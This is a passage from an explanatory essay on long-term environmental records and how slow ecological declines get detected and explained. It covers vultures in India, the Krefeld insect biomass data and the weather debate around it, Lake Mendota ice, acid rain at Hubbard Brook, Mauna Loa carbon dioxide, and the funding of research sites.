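Without vultures, carcasses rotted in the open or fed stray dogs, which spread rabies. Some farmers and tanneries dumped remains in rivers. In a 2024 paper in the *American Economic Review*, Eyal Frank of the University of Chicago and Anant Sudarshan of the University of Warwick estimated the effect of the loss of vultures on human deaths.

No one had counted vultures in each district, so the economists used maps of suitable habitat to separate districts that probably once had many vultures from those that probably had few. They compared how death rates in the two groups changed after 1994, when cheap generic diclofenac had begun to spread. Suppose the annual rate fell from 9.0 to 8.7 deaths per thousand people in districts with few vultures, but rose from 9.0 to 9.1 where there had been many. The economists would attribute the difference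 of 0.4 to the loss of the birds, assuming that death rates in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Frank and Sudarshan found that losing the vultures raised human death rates by more than 4 per cent. They estimated that it caused about 100,000 extra deaths a year between 2000 and 2005, or half a million in all. Death rates in the two groups of districts had followed similar paths before 1994, which supports the comparison. Sales of rabies vaccine also rose, and water quality worsened in the districts that had lost vultures.

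Frank and Sudarshan's estimate of about half a million human deaths is much less certain than the link between diclofenac and the vultures' deaths. India's registration of deaths was incomplete in those years. If clerks in the vulture districts began recording a larger share of deaths, recorded deaths would rise even if no more people were dying. India's economy was also changing quickly, at different rates in different places. Rabies can explain only a small part of the estimate, since a common figure for all rabies deaths in India is about 20,000 a year. An earlier study by Anil Markandya and colleagues, which considered only rabies, attributed about 48,000 deaths to the loss of vultures over fourteen years. Most of the deaths in Frank and Sudarshan's estimate must therefore come from dirty water and other infections, but they had little direct evidence that these were the causes. Losing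 the vultures probably killed people, but the number could be well below half a million.

### How long each step took

| | TBT and snails | Diclofenac and vultures |
|---|---|---|
| First sign in the field | 1969–70 | 1996 |
| Cause identified | 1981 (mud snails), 1986 (dogwhelks) | 2004 |
| First ban | 1982 (France) | 2006 (India, Nepal, Pakistan) |
| Wider controls | 2008 (IMO convention in force) | 2015 (large human vials in India) |

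It took about eleven years to identify TBT as the cause and about eight to identify diclofenac. Jensen had identified PCBs only about two years after starting his survey, because the unknown substance was in his samples and he could study it directly. Blaber and Prakash had observed only an effect, which many things might have caused.

How quickly governments acted depended on more than the strength of the evidence. France took no action when TBT paint was destroying a snail that ate oysters, but restricted the paint before the decisive dogwhelk research because oyster growers were losing money. Governments in South Asia acted on diclofenac about two years after the *Nature* paper, helped by a safe and affordable substitute and by a vulture decline so fast that it was hard to dispute. Regulating international shipping took far longer because ships can buy their paint in any country.

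Both causes produced distinctive damage. Matthiessen and Gibbs, in *A critical appraisal of the evidence for tributyltin-mediated endocrine disruption in molluscs*, describe the field evidence linking TBT to imposex as abundant and undisputed. Almost nothing else in a harbour causes imposex, in which female snails grow a penis. In the vultures, Oaks found gout, so he had a specific kidney failure to explain. If TBT had only made snails a little smaller, researchers would also have had to consider temperature, food and crowding. The investigators could also reproduce the damage at doses the animals encountered in the wild. In both cases, people could recognise the decline because someone had recorded earlier figures, often for another purpose.

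### Animals nobody counts and effects nobody can see

Vultures are large, gather in groups and nest in conspicuous colonies, yet they had been declining for several years before anyone documented it. Estimates that India originally had tens of millions of vultures are little more than guesses. The same road surveys later showed that Egyptian and red-headed vultures were also declining steeply. Their apparent good health had earlier seemed to support the idea of a virus specific to *Gyps* vultures. These two species are more scattered than *Gyps* vultures, and fewer people had been watching them. A comparable loss among small or nocturnal animals, or among most insects, could easily go unnoticed.

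Observers can also watch a common animal for years without noticing what is happening to it. To see imposex, someone has to take the snail out of its shell and know what a normal female looks like. Blaber saw it because he was dissecting the animals. A visitor who only counted dogwhelks on the same rocks in 1970 would have thought the population was healthy. The snails had been failing to breed for years before their numbers fell.

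Damage is even harder to detect when it makes an animal more vulnerable to something else. Santillo and colleagues describe high levels of TBT and its breakdown products in bottlenose dolphins that died in large numbers on American coasts, and in Californian sea otters with infectious diseases. TBT may have weakened their immune systems, but an observer would have found only an animal that had died of an infection.

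## Repeated counts by amateurs: the Krefeld insect record

Hardly anyone counts insects other than butterflies, bees and a few other popular groups. One of the few long records of flying insects in general comes from Krefeld, a German city on the Rhine near the Dutch border, where enthusiasts founded the Entomological Society Krefeld in 1905. The broadcaster DW described the people behind the record as volunteers, while the society calls itself scientific and professional. Its methods were stricter than people might expect of amateurs. Kolbert (2020) reported in *Where have all the insects gone?* that its collection fills a former school with tens of thousands of bottles of insects in alcohol.

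### Weighing insects by the bottle

The society used Malaise traps, which look like small tents of netting. Insects that fly into the net tend to climb, and at the top they enter a bottle of alcohol. The traps ran day and night from spring to autumn, and members emptied them every eleven days on average. Members used traps of the same size, colours and netting, and set them up in the same orientation, so that catches from different decades would be comparable.

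According to *Bestandsrückgänge von Fluginsekten in Offenlandbiotopen der Kulturlandschaft*, slides by Sorg, the society's head curator, one trap caught more than 100,000 insects a year, usually from well over 1,000 species. Identifying them all would have taken specialists a very long time, but weighing a bottle takes minutes. The society had weighed its catches since 1987. It wanted a measure of quantity for judging the state of nature reserves and an archive of specimens, identified or not, for future research.

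Members weighed the insects wet to keep them in good condition for identification. Alcohol clinging to them adds weight, so the members tipped each catch onto a tilted steel sieve and waited until ten seconds passed between drips. In a test of 84 weighings of four catches, the results differed from the average by only 0.4 per cent.

### A return to two old sites

The first sign of a decline appeared in the society's bulletin, in *Ermittlung der Biomassen flugaktiver Insekten im Naturschutzgebiet Orbroicher Bruch mit Malaise Fallen*, by Sorg, Schwan and colleagues (2013). Members had trapped insects at two sites in a reserve near Krefeld in 1989 and did so again in 2013. *Dramatischer Rückgang bei Insekten*, in *Melanargia*, reports that the catch fell from 1,117 grams to 257 at one site and from 1,426 to 294 at the other.

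The same people had used the same method both times, but 2013 might just have been a poor year. They trapped there again in 2014 and returned to more than a dozen other old sites, with similar results. The discovery was a by-product of other work. The society had originally set out to compare types of reserve, and for most of the period it had moved its traps from place to place.

### The 2017 analysis

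The society then worked with ecologists at Radboud University in the Netherlands and elsewhere. *More than 75 percent decline over 27 years in total flying insect biomass* (Hallmann, Sorg and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1,503 catches made at 63 sites between 1989 and 2016. The insects weighed 53.5 kilograms in all. Fifty-seven of the sites were in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia.

Some bottles had collected insects for longer than others, so the researchers modelled the catch for each day and added up the days that each bottle covered. In simplified form, the model was:

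log(daily catch) = c + r × year + season + habitat + site

Here c is a constant and r is the yearly trend. The researchers estimated r at −0.063, so each year's catch was e^(−0.063), or 0.939, times the previous year's, a fall of 6.1 per cent. Over 27 years this leaves 0.939²⁷, or about 18 per cent, of the original catch, a midsummer loss of about 82 per cent. Losses were smaller in spring and autumn, and the researchers estimated the decline for the whole season from April to October at 76.7 per cent.

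The society had trapped at 37 of the 63 sites in only one year, at 20 sites in two years, at five sites in three years and at one site in four years. It avoided trapping at the same place every year because the traps might deplete the insects. A site with a single year of data cannot show a trend. It can only be compared with other sites in other years, and that comparison is misleading if the early sites were naturally richer in insects.

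The site term in the model allows for lasting differences between places, but it cannot fully separate the effects of place and time at sites with only one year of data. Traps in nutrient-rich grassland and similar habitats caught 43 per cent more than traps in heath and dunes. If the society had trapped only in the first kind of habitat in 1989 and only in the second in 2016, the change of habitat alone would have produced an apparent fall of 1 − 1/1.43, or 30 per cent. That error would be serious, but much smaller than the reported decline. The researchers repeated the analysis using only the 26 sites with more than one year of data and found a decline of 76.2 per cent.

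### Uneven years and unrepresentative places

Coverage over time was also uneven. The society trapped at 23 sites in 2014 but at no more than four in any year from 2003 to 2012, and it has no data for 1996, 1998 or 2002. Catches from the same year share that year's weather and other conditions. *Accounting for year effects and sampling error in temporal analyses of population and biodiversity change* warns that treating such observations as independent exaggerates the amount of evidence. Nearly a quarter of the Krefeld catches came from 2014, and Hallmann and colleagues did not include a separate term for year-specific effects. Their margin of error for the seasonal decline, 74.8 to 78.5 per cent, is therefore probably too narrow. One remedy is to add a random term for each year, though *Random year intercepts in mixed models help to assess uncertainties in insect population trends* (Weiss,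 Wehrden and Linde, 2023) describes this as controversial.

Another objection is that the sites were not chosen to represent Germany. Dauber (2024), in *Where have all the insects gone?*, points out that the society's studies were not designed to follow long-term change, and that the analysis combined whatever individual studies existed. Choosing sites where insects are unusually plentiful can also make it look as if numbers have fallen when they haven't. The 2017 results are good evidence of decline in lowland reserves in western Germany, but much weaker evidence of decline anywhere else.

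### What the weight leaves out

The total weight of a catch can fall because many species have declined or because a few common ones have. *Are Findings of Key Insect Metrics Generalizable Across Different Taxa in Malaise Trap Samples?* (2025) notes that flies tend to dominate these traps, so a falling weight may mostly reflect a loss of flies. Weight can also hide a loss of species. A Bavarian survey in 2019 found about as much insect biomass on intensively farmed land as in meadows and forests, but far fewer species.

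Even so, weight and diversity often change together. In *Insektenmonitoring mit Malaisefallen*, Haase, Sinclair and colleagues found that biomass and species numbers followed roughly parallel patterns in Hesse, Germany, in both years of their study. Hallmann's group later studied hoverflies, a family of flies that specialists can identify, and concluded that losses of biomass accompanied losses of species. Weight seems to be a fair warning sign, but it does not show which insects need help.

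### Declines elsewhere

The Krefeld decline is steep compared with most others. *Insect biomass density* (2023) says that many studies point to losses of 1 to 2 per cent a year, which would add up to 24 to 42 per cent over 27 years. In Britain, suction traps 12 metres tall ran at four sites from 1973 to 2002, and the weight of insects caught fell at only one. Those traps catch high-flying insects, whereas a Malaise trap catches insects within about a metre of the ground, so both records may be right.

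The best-known synthesis is by Roel van Klink and colleagues, who combined 166 long-term surveys in *Science* in 2020. On average, land insects declined by about 9 per cent a decade, while freshwater insects increased by about 11 per cent. At that rate, land insects would have fallen by about 22 per cent in 27 years, less than a third of the Krefeld figure. Critics objected that some freshwater surveys covered disturbed or newly created habitats, where an increase might not be representative of rivers and lakes in general. Most of the surveys also came from Europe and North America. A later analysis by van Klink's group in *Nature* found that once-abundant species accounted for much of the loss on land, which may help explain why the total weight of a catch can fall so far.

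Two American studies published in 2025 also found declines. Collin Edwards and colleagues combined data from 35 butterfly monitoring programmes and found that total numbers fell by 22 per cent between 2000 and 2020. Keith Sockman of the University of North Carolina counted flying insects in a remote mountain meadow in Colorado in 15 summers between 2004 and 2024. Their numbers fell by 6.6 per cent a year, slightly faster than at Krefeld, although there was little farming or other human disturbance nearby. One meadow cannot show what is happening across the continent, but the result shows that a decline this steep can happen without intensive farming nearby.

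Journals may publish dramatic declines more readily than stable counts, so the published average may overstate the decline. Few specialists now doubt that many land insects have declined, but the rate varies greatly between places and insect groups.

### What the 2017 team could test

Hallmann and colleagues looked for the cause of the decline by adding information about each site to their model. If a factor had been responsible, including it should have removed much of the yearly trend.

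| Possible cause | Available information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Temperature, rain and wind from 169 stations; frost and rain in the previous winter | Explained much of the variation in catches, but not the decline |
| Land use | Aerial photographs from 1989–94 and 2012–15, covering 200 metres around each trap | Hardly changed the trend |
| Vegetation | Plant species within 50 metres of each trap | Hardly changed the trend |
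| Pesticides, fertiliser and ploughing | None | Not tested |

Together, the measured changes should have left the insects stable or increased them by about 8 per cent. The researchers suggested more intensive farming as a plausible cause, since fields enclosed 94 per cent of the sites. This was a reasonable guess, but they reached it partly by elimination and had not measured the farming practices they suspected. One of their results does not fit it well, because insects declined more slowly at sites with more arable land within 200 metres. However, those sites had fewer insects to lose, and the aerial photographs could not show what farmers sprayed.

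### Could the weather explain it?

In spring 2022 Jörg Müller, an ecologist at the University of Würzburg, noticed surprisingly large numbers of insects in forests and meadows. According to the University of Würzburg's *Important Additional Driver of Insect Decline Identified* (2023), his team then set traps and found that the average biomass was almost as high as the highest values in the Krefeld data. This prompted them to reanalyse those data.

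*Weather explains the decline and rise of insect biomass over 34 years* (Müller, Hothorn and colleagues, 2023) used more detailed weather records than the 2017 study. It included departures from normal weather during earlier stages of the insects' lives as well as conditions while the traps were open. A warm, dry winter can kill insects before they emerge, a cold, wet spring can stop them hatching, and a cool, wet summer keeps adults from feeding and breeding. The researchers argued that such conditions had become more frequent, especially from 2005. After accounting for the weather, they found no clear remaining trend.

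A model with many weather variables can fit an old record by chance. If winters became warmer while farmers also changed their pesticides, a model that includes only winter weather may attribute the whole decline to it. The team therefore tested its model on separate catches from 2016 to 2022 and reported that it predicted them well, including higher catches in recent years. This was stronger evidence than the fit to the old data, and much of the later argument was about how reliable those catches were.

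Mühlethaler, Köthe and colleagues (2024), in *No recovery in the biomass of flying insects over the last decade*, objected that Müller's team had used a different type of trap for the new catches. The team corrected for this, but trap types differ in what they catch. The critics also thought that the good predictions relied too much on weather within each year. Any model that accounts for insects flying on warm days will predict bigger catches in warm weeks than in cold ones, even if it doesn't explain a change over decades.

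Hallmann and colleagues published a formal response, *Weather anomalies cannot explain insect decline*, in *Nature* in March 2025. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Weather not the sole cause of ongoing insect decline* summarises their criticisms of the models, methods and locations. Some of the new catches came from artificial clearings in forests, where insects are naturally more plentiful, so they could not show that insects had recovered in reserves generally. In Radboud University's *Nijmegen Ecologists Refute Insect Study in Nature*, Hans de Kroon, one of the researchers, accepted that climate change affects insects but said the weather paper diverted attention from habitat loss, pesticides and fertiliser. *Nature* printed a reply from Müller's team directly after the response.

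The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. In *Witterung und Witterungsanomalien erklären den Rückgang und Anstieg der Insektenbiomasse in Deutschland* (2024), Müller, Hothorn and colleagues confirmed the drastic decline in the Krefeld catches. They argued that weather dominated the trend in weight but not in the number of species, for which land use remained important. They acknowledged that they could only infer a link with climate change because the record was too short. Their central claim, that weather explains nearly the whole trend in weight, remains doubtful because it rests on new catches from places that differ from the old ones.

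### Traps that record an outcome

The Krefeld society's members recorded the total weight of insects in their traps, but a smaller catch looks much the same whether a pesticide, a drought or a lack of flowers has caused it. With the vultures, researchers had diseased kidneys to investigate, and the drug was still in the bodies. The society had kept its insects but had no matching record of what farmers sprayed nearby.

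The choice of sites made it harder to identify the cause of the decline. To separate two possible causes, researchers need places where one changed and the other did not. Almost all the Krefeld sites were small lowland reserves among fields, in one region with similar weather, and farming and climate changed around all of them in the same decades. Weighing insects at the same sites for more years would measure the decline more precisely, but would do little to separate causes that continue to change together.

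Several causes may also combine. The 2024 review *Insect Decline* cites evidence that intensive land use worsens the effects of extreme weather. A large population in good habitat can recover from a bad summer, whereas a small one surrounded by fields may die out. In that case, there may be no single answer to what share of the decline is due to weather.

### Measurements along the edge of the field

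A project called DINA tried to fill some of the gaps. In 2020 and 2021 its researchers, who included members of the Krefeld society, set traps at 21 reserves across Germany. At each one they placed five traps about 25 metres apart, in a line running from a field into the reserve. They collected 1,621 samples and also studied plants, the surrounding land and pesticide residues.

Mühlethaler and colleagues found insect biomass as low as in the Krefeld data for 2007–2016. This counts against a general recovery by 2021, but it does not contradict Müller's large catches of 2022, because DINA's trapping had ended by then. The comparison with the old data is indirect, as most of the reserves were in other parts of the country. Catches at single sites changed by as much as 51 per cent between the two years, so two seasons of data are weak evidence of a trend.

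In 2020, reserves with more farmland within two kilometres tended to have fewer insects, but the pattern was weak enough that it could have been due to chance, and it almost vanished in 2021. Carsten Brühl and colleagues, who also worked on DINA, tested insects from the traps and reported in 2021 that the samples contained residues of about 17 pesticides on average. Insects in nature reserves are therefore exposed to farm chemicals, but the finding does not show how many the chemicals kill.

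After the first year, some farmers sowed strips of wildflowers near the traps, possibly because of the research. At two sites, the largest catches then came from the former cropland instead of the reserve. This suggests that flowers can attract insects quickly, but the sowing interfered with the comparison between fields and reserves. Other landowners withdrew permission for traps on their fields, so the researchers had to move those traps.

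### Effects on policy and monitoring

The 2017 paper received worldwide coverage, some of it describing an insect "Armageddon". Dauber, who directs a German federal institute for biodiversity research, says that it opened a "political window", even though scientists had known for decades that wildlife on farmland was in trouble. In 2019 more than 1.7 million people in Bavaria signed a petition to protect bees and other wildlife, and the state parliament adopted its proposals. The federal government announced an insect protection programme the same year, and in 2021 it restricted weedkillers and many insecticides in nature reserves. The Krefeld figures were one reason among others for these measures, and they gave campaigners a simple number to cite. Politicians acted on likely causes without waiting for scientists to agree on their relative importance.

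Germany also began to monitor insects more systematically. *Upscaling biodiversity monitoring* (2024) describes a national network of Malaise traps in forests, grassland, farmland and towns. Researchers weighed the catches and analysed the DNA in 1,815 samples, from which they estimated that the traps had caught 31,846 insect species. DNA analysis helps to identify which species are present, which a total weight does not show. A separate federal programme, MonVIA, is developing ways to monitor wildlife on farmland, including wild bees, with help from volunteers.

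The national network's guide, published by the research centre UFZ, calls for continuous trapping at the same sites for more than ten years. It also calls for sites where other instruments, such as a weather station, measure as many relevant physical conditions as possible. Pesticide use is harder to follow because individual farmers hold most of the detailed records.

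## Long-term research sites and slow change

The guide for Germany's insect network calls for more than ten years of trapping at the same sites. Ten years would probably reveal a decline as steep as Krefeld's, but many environmental changes are much slower. John Magnuson, a lake ecologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, called the period in which such changes go unnoticed the "invisible present", a phrase he first used with two colleagues in 1983.

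Magnuson (1995) explains in *The Invisible Present* that people may remember that last winter brought little snow, or that they caught more fish a few years ago. Hardly anyone senses change over decades precisely, so people tend to think of the world as static on that scale. They are even worse at connecting a slow change with its cause. Magnuson (1990) warned in *Long-Term Ecological Research and the Invisible Present* that without long-term research, environmental managers can make "serious misjudgments".

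### Ice on Lake Mendota

Magnuson's main example was Lake Mendota, next to his university. People in Madison traded in lake ice, so they had a commercial reason to note when the lake froze and thawed. The record goes back to the 1850s. The earliest dates come from newspapers, according to *Long-term ice phenology records spanning up to 578 years for 78 lakes* (Sharma, Filazzola and colleagues, 2022). Weather observers had taken over by the 1880s, and the state climatology office has kept the record for the last six decades.

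The Wisconsin State Climatology Office's *History of Ice Freezing and Thawing on Lake Mendota* gives an average of 102 days of ice a winter. The longest season was 161 days, in 1880–81, and the shortest was 21 days, in 2001–02. By late 2025 the average for the latest five winters was down to 74 days.

Sandrock (2025), in *Declining ice duration and changing ice quality drive key under-ice ecological changes*, calculated that Mendota lost 1.8 days of ice per decade between 1856 and 2024, or about 30 days in all. Someone who watched the lake for ten years would have had to notice a loss of less than two days, when one winter can easily differ from the next by weeks. Sandrock also reports trends from shorter records in Wisconsin:

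| Lakes | Period | Ice lost per decade | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendota | 1856–2024 | 1.8 days | Yes |
| Mendota and Monona | 1968–1988 | 9.2 days | No |
| Northern lakes | 1981–2015 | 3.7 days | No |
| Seven northern lakes | 1982–2024 | 1.2 days | No |

The two estimates for the northern lakes differ by a factor of three, although their periods overlap by more than thirty years. According to Magnuson's slides, *Lake Ice* (University of Wisconsin–Stevens Point), it takes 20 or even 50 years of records to see just the direction of a trend.

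The freezing date has shifted too. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Where Does Lake Mendota's 2025 Freeze Date Rank in the 170-Year Record?* (2026) reports that the lake froze in December in 22 of the 25 winters before 1975, in 20 of the next 25, and in only 12 since 2000. In the winter of 2025–26, it froze on 1 January.

A long ice record is less useful without biological records from the same years. At Lake Atnsjøen in Norway, researchers found a clear decline in ice over the long record, but not over the shorter period for which they had biological data. *Impacts of climate and reduced ice cover on trophic structure* therefore treats links between ice and the lake's organisms as signs of sensitivity to year-to-year variation. The data could not show that the organisms were responding to the long-term loss of ice.

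### Acid rain at Hubbard Brook

The US Forest Service established the Hubbard Brook Experimental Forest in the White Mountains of New Hampshire in 1955 to study water. In 1963 Herbert Bormann, Gene Likens, Noye Johnson and Robert Pierce began using its small valleys to work out nutrient budgets, which track how much of each nutrient enters and leaves the forest. Likens compared reading a stream's chemistry to a physician reading a blood test, according to The World's *One of the largest 'test tubes' in science is an 8,000-acre forest* (2016).

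The rock under these valleys lets little water through, so nearly all the water that does not return to the air flows past a gauge at the bottom. If, for example, rain and snow bring 2 kilograms of calcium to each hectare in a year and the stream carries away 12, the valley's rock, soil and plants have together lost 10 kilograms per hectare. To calculate this loss, the researchers had to analyse the rain and snow as well as the stream, though they were not looking for acid.

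The first rain samples had an average pH of about 4.1, according to the Cary Institute, a research centre that Likens later founded, whereas unpolluted rain has a pH of about 5.2. Each one-point drop in pH means ten times as much acidity, so the samples were about 13 times as acidic as unpolluted rain. The U.S. Forest Service puts the figure at nearly 100 times, but that fits only the most acidic samples. The researchers first suspected a measurement error, as Dobson had with his low ozone readings at Halley. Likens recalled in CBS News' *What happened to acid rain?* that they did not know where the acid came from or how long the rain had been acidic.

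### Tracing the acid to sulphur emissions

The first clue was that the rain contained a lot of sulphate, which forms when sulphur dioxide from burning coal and oil reacts in the air to make sulphuric acid. But the forest was remote and had no large source of sulphur dioxide nearby, so the researchers needed to know whether rain elsewhere was also acidic.

In 1969 Likens moved to Cornell University, set up collectors in the Finger Lakes region of New York, and found that the rain there was about as acidic as at Hubbard Brook, hundreds of kilometres away. He also visited Svante Odén, a Swedish soil scientist who had linked acid rain in Scandinavia to pollution from other parts of Europe. Likens, Bormann and Johnson published their findings in 1972, and in 1974 Likens and Bormann described acid rain in *Science* as a regional problem. A report by the National Academies, which advise the US government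 on science, cited these papers in a chapter on evidence that sulphur oxides travelled across whole regions.

A regional pattern did not show which emissions had reached Hubbard Brook, so researchers later traced air masses backwards from the forest, as others would do for CFC-11 in East Asia. They found that the amount of sulphate falling on the forest was strongly related to sulphur dioxide emissions hundreds or thousands of kilometres away.

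Hubbard Brook's record began too late to show when the rain had become acid, because even the first samples were polluted. Other research suggested that acid rain had begun in eastern North America in the 1950s. Halley had about twenty years of normal ozone readings before the decline. The Hubbard Brook team had no such baseline and recognised the problem only because chemists knew roughly how acid clean rain should be.

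Lecture notes in Appalachian State University's *The Hubbard Brook Ecosystem Studies* credit the ecologist Eville Gorham with finding acid deposition in the 1950s, though the Hubbard Brook papers brought it to public attention. The Asahi Glass Foundation (2003), which awarded Likens and Bormann its Blue Planet Prize, is therefore too generous in crediting the Hubbard Brook study with discovering acid rain in North America. The study's larger contribution was a continuous record from a place far from any smelter or power station.

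Regulation took much longer. Congress ordered a ten-year research programme in 1980, and the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations. By then, Likens and his colleagues had been collecting acid rain for 27 years.

### Calcium lost from the soil

*Long-term monitoring is essential to effective environmental policy* (2018), a Cary Institute press release, reports that the acidity of Hubbard Brook's rain and snow had fallen by about 80 per cent since 1970. That is a pH rise of about 0.7. If the damage had depended only on current rain, the streams should have recovered almost as quickly.

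They did not, because decades of acid rain had changed the soil. Soil particles hold calcium, magnesium and other positively charged nutrients, called base cations. Hydrogen ions from the acid displace them. Sulphate is negatively charged and must travel with positive ions, so it carries the displaced calcium into the stream. While the soil has plenty of calcium, this exchange neutralises much of the acid. When calcium runs low, the water stays more acidic and dissolves aluminium, which is poisonous to fish and tree roots.

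Likens, Charles Driscoll and Donald Buso reported in *Science* in 1996 that Hubbard Brook's soil had lost a large amount of calcium, and that the loss was delaying the stream's recovery. Rain was also supplying less calcium than before, partly because industry was emitting less dust. Nobody could have seen this delayed effect in a three- or four-year study.

The amount of calcium lost from soil and plants is harder to establish than the acidity of the rain, because researchers cannot directly measure weathering across a whole valley. In the earlier example, the valley loses 10 kilograms of calcium a year. If weathering of rock releases 7 kilograms, the soil and plants lose 3, but if it releases 9, they lose only 1. In 2002, Joel Blum and colleagues complicated the estimate by reporting that fungi on tree roots may take calcium directly from a mineral called apatite.

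An experiment provided stronger evidence that the missing calcium mattered. In 1999 a helicopter spread a calcium mineral over one valley to replace roughly the amount of calcium that researchers thought acid rain had removed. Over the next fifteen years, trees there produced about a fifth more wood than trees in an untreated area. About ten years after the treatment, the valley's stream also began to carry away much more nitrogen, which the researchers had not expected.

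Recovery elsewhere has been uneven too. Driscoll and Fakharaei write that surface waters in North America and Europe have improved somewhat as emissions have fallen, but that forest soils and living things have generally lagged behind.

### Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa

Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began measuring carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, in March 1958. Unlike the Hubbard Brook team, he started with a hypothesis about the hazard. Scientists already suspected that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was building up in the air, but earlier measurements were too scattered to show whether it was. Money from the International Geophysical Year, the programme that also supported ozone measurements at Halley, helped him start.

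Keeling first found a yearly cycle. Between May and early autumn, northern plants take up more carbon dioxide than living things release, and the concentration at Mauna Loa falls by about 6 parts per million, then rises again over the winter. In the early years the annual average was increasing by less than 1 part per million, so a scientist who compared a May reading with a September one would have concluded that carbon dioxide was falling. Keeling needed frequent, precise measurements over complete years to separate the long-term rise from the yearly cycle.

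The annual average concentration of carbon dioxide in the air increased from about 316 parts per million in 1959 to about 425 in 2024. The measurements also turned out to reflect more than fossil fuel use. For example, the growth rate changes with El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and the seasonal swing has widened, a sign that northern plants have become more active.

### Networks of research sites

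Bormann and Likens had to keep finding money for Hubbard Brook themselves. In 1980 the US National Science Foundation started the Long Term Ecological Research (LTER) network to support such work more steadily. The network began with six sites, including the Andrews forest in Oregon and a group of lakes in northern Wisconsin. It now has just under thirty, ranging from Arctic tundra to cities. Hubbard Brook joined in the 1980s.

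Every site studies five core subjects:

- how much plants grow
- the populations of selected species
- the build-up and decay of organic matter
- the movement of nutrients and other inorganic substances
- disturbances such as fires and storms

Each site in the network chooses its own questions and methods within these subjects, since a method for a prairie would be useless on a coral reef. Advocates of adaptive monitoring, in which researchers revise their questions as answers come in without interrupting the data record, have drawn on Hubbard Brook's experience.

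Australia's Terrestrial Ecosystem Research Network (TERN), which the federal government began funding in 2009, uses the same field survey method everywhere, so researchers can compare a desert plot directly with one in a woodland. Surveyors have visited more than 800 one-hectare plots. At each plot, they record the plants at 1,010 points along ten lines and take samples of soil and vegetation.

Sparrow, Edwards and colleagues, several of whom worked for TERN, argue in *Effective ecosystem monitoring requires a multi‐scaled approach* (2020) that standardised surveillance is good for establishing what is changing and by how much, while targeted studies are better at finding causes. They add that targeted studies from different places are hard to combine. Hubbard Brook fits this division only partly, because its detailed budgets revealed a change that nobody had set out to find.

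### Changing a method without breaking the series

A change in method, like the differences between ozone instruments at Halley, can look like a change in the environment. Observers count Lake Mendota as frozen when ice covers at least half of it and reaches from Picnic Point to Maple Bluff. If a new observer waited for complete cover and recorded the freeze five days later, the error would equal about 28 years of the lake's trend.

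At Otsego Lake in New York, early observers may have watched from a village at the southern end, where they could not see the part that usually freezes last. Sharma and colleagues therefore warn that some freezing dates from the early records may be too early. They recommend using one definition for each lake throughout its record, even if definitions differ between lakes.

Researchers sometimes have good reason to change methods, such as when an old instrument breaks or a better one becomes available. They usually run both methods together for a while so that they can correct for any difference between them. For example, if a new pH meter read 0.1 higher than the old one on the same samples, switching meters without an overlap would make the rain suddenly appear 21 per cent less acid.

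The same approach works with human observers. When a second person recorded the thaw at Cobbosseecontee Lake in Maine, researchers adjusted the dates by the average difference between the two observers. At Green Lake in Wisconsin, observers have long judged freezing by ice along a line between two points. They recently began noting when the whole lake was frozen, but they kept the old record going.

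Researchers at long-term sites also distinguish between measurements they must keep and those they can drop. In Wisconsin, North Temperate Lakes LTER's *1991 NTL Proposal* (1991) treated the primary lakes as the core of the programme and allowed the secondary lakes, and the measurements taken on them, to change. The team included Lake Mendota, then a secondary lake, because of its long history. *Chemistry of precipitation, streamwater, and lakewater from the Hubbard Brook Ecosystem Study* (Buso, Likens and Eaton, 2000) describes where and how the Hubbard Brook team had collected and analysed its water since 1963. Without such records, later researchers may be unable to tell whether a shift in the data comes from a new laboratory procedure or a change in the stream.

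### How records end

Most research grants last a few years, which is too short to detect a trend like Mendota's. An LTER grant lasts six years, and researchers must then compete to renew it. This encourages them to keep producing new results, but a measurement that has shown nothing new for six years can look like a waste of money even if it is about to become useful. Two of the original six sites, Coweeta in North Carolina and North Inlet in South Carolina, no longer belong to the network.

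Even famous series have gaps. Budget cuts interrupted Keeling's Mauna Loa measurements for several months in 1964. In 2022 lava from the volcano cut the observatory's road and power supply, and scientists temporarily took measurements on neighbouring Maunakea instead.

Records also depend on individuals. Daniel Smiley noted when Mohonk Lake in New York froze and thawed every winter from 1932 until he died in 1989. Staff at a research centre named after him then took over and trained a group of volunteers in 2014. The series survived because an institution already existed to continue it. A record kept by one professor on a series of personal grants has no successor unless someone arranges one.

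Sometimes a funder stops supporting a whole group of sites. In 2017 TERN stopped funding Australia's Long Term Ecological Research Network, which linked twelve long-running field studies. Dozens of scientists protested in *Science*. The network still closed, though some of its studies received other funding.

### American funding in 2025 and 2026

The White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress cut it by only a few per cent. The White House also proposed closing NOAA's research arm, which Congress also rejected. The closure would have threatened the agency's own carbon dioxide measurements at Mauna Loa, which NOAA has run alongside the Scripps series since 1974.

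The Forest Service then became the main concern. On 31 March 2026 it announced a reorganisation that could close 57 of its 77 research facilities. OPB's *The Forest Service wants to close research hubs to save money* (2026) reports that three days later the president's 2027 budget proposed no money for Forest Service research, down from $309 million in 2026. Congress would have to approve the cut. According to Senator Shaheen's office, lawmakers had told the agency to use part of its 2026 research money to prioritise staffing at long-established experimental forests.

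The closure list included Bartlett Experimental Forest in New Hampshire, where researchers have recorded changes in vegetation for 90 years. The Forest Service said that consolidation would unify its research priorities and reduce duplicated administration, and that employees would move to other sites (NEPM, *Bartlett Experimental Forest to close as part of Forest Service consolidation plan*, 2026). Moving the staff would not necessarily preserve the record, which depends on someone returning to measure the same trees.

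Hubbard Brook was not on the list, though its position was unclear for several weeks. On 11 May New Hampshire's governor, Kelly Ayotte, announced that it would stay open and that the Forest Service would reconsider closing Bartlett. NHPR's *Hubbard Brook to remain open amid U.S. Forest Service reorganization* (2026) reports that Hubbard Brook's director credited the governor and both of the state's senators. The chairwoman of the Hubbard Brook Research Foundation told Valley News (2026) that being the only experimental forest with its own foundation also helped. Both explanations may be right, but less famous sites with useful records probably cannot count on similar support.

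The future of other sites was still uncertain at the end of August. OPB's *Research projects in the Pacific Northwest's experimental forests face funding uncertainty* (2026) describes doubts about research at the Andrews forest, one of the six original LTER sites. An opinion article in Eos, an earth-science magazine, argues that protecting money and jobs is not enough, and that an agency should have to plan who will look after a research station's records before cutting the station back.

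## Stored samples: asking new questions of old material

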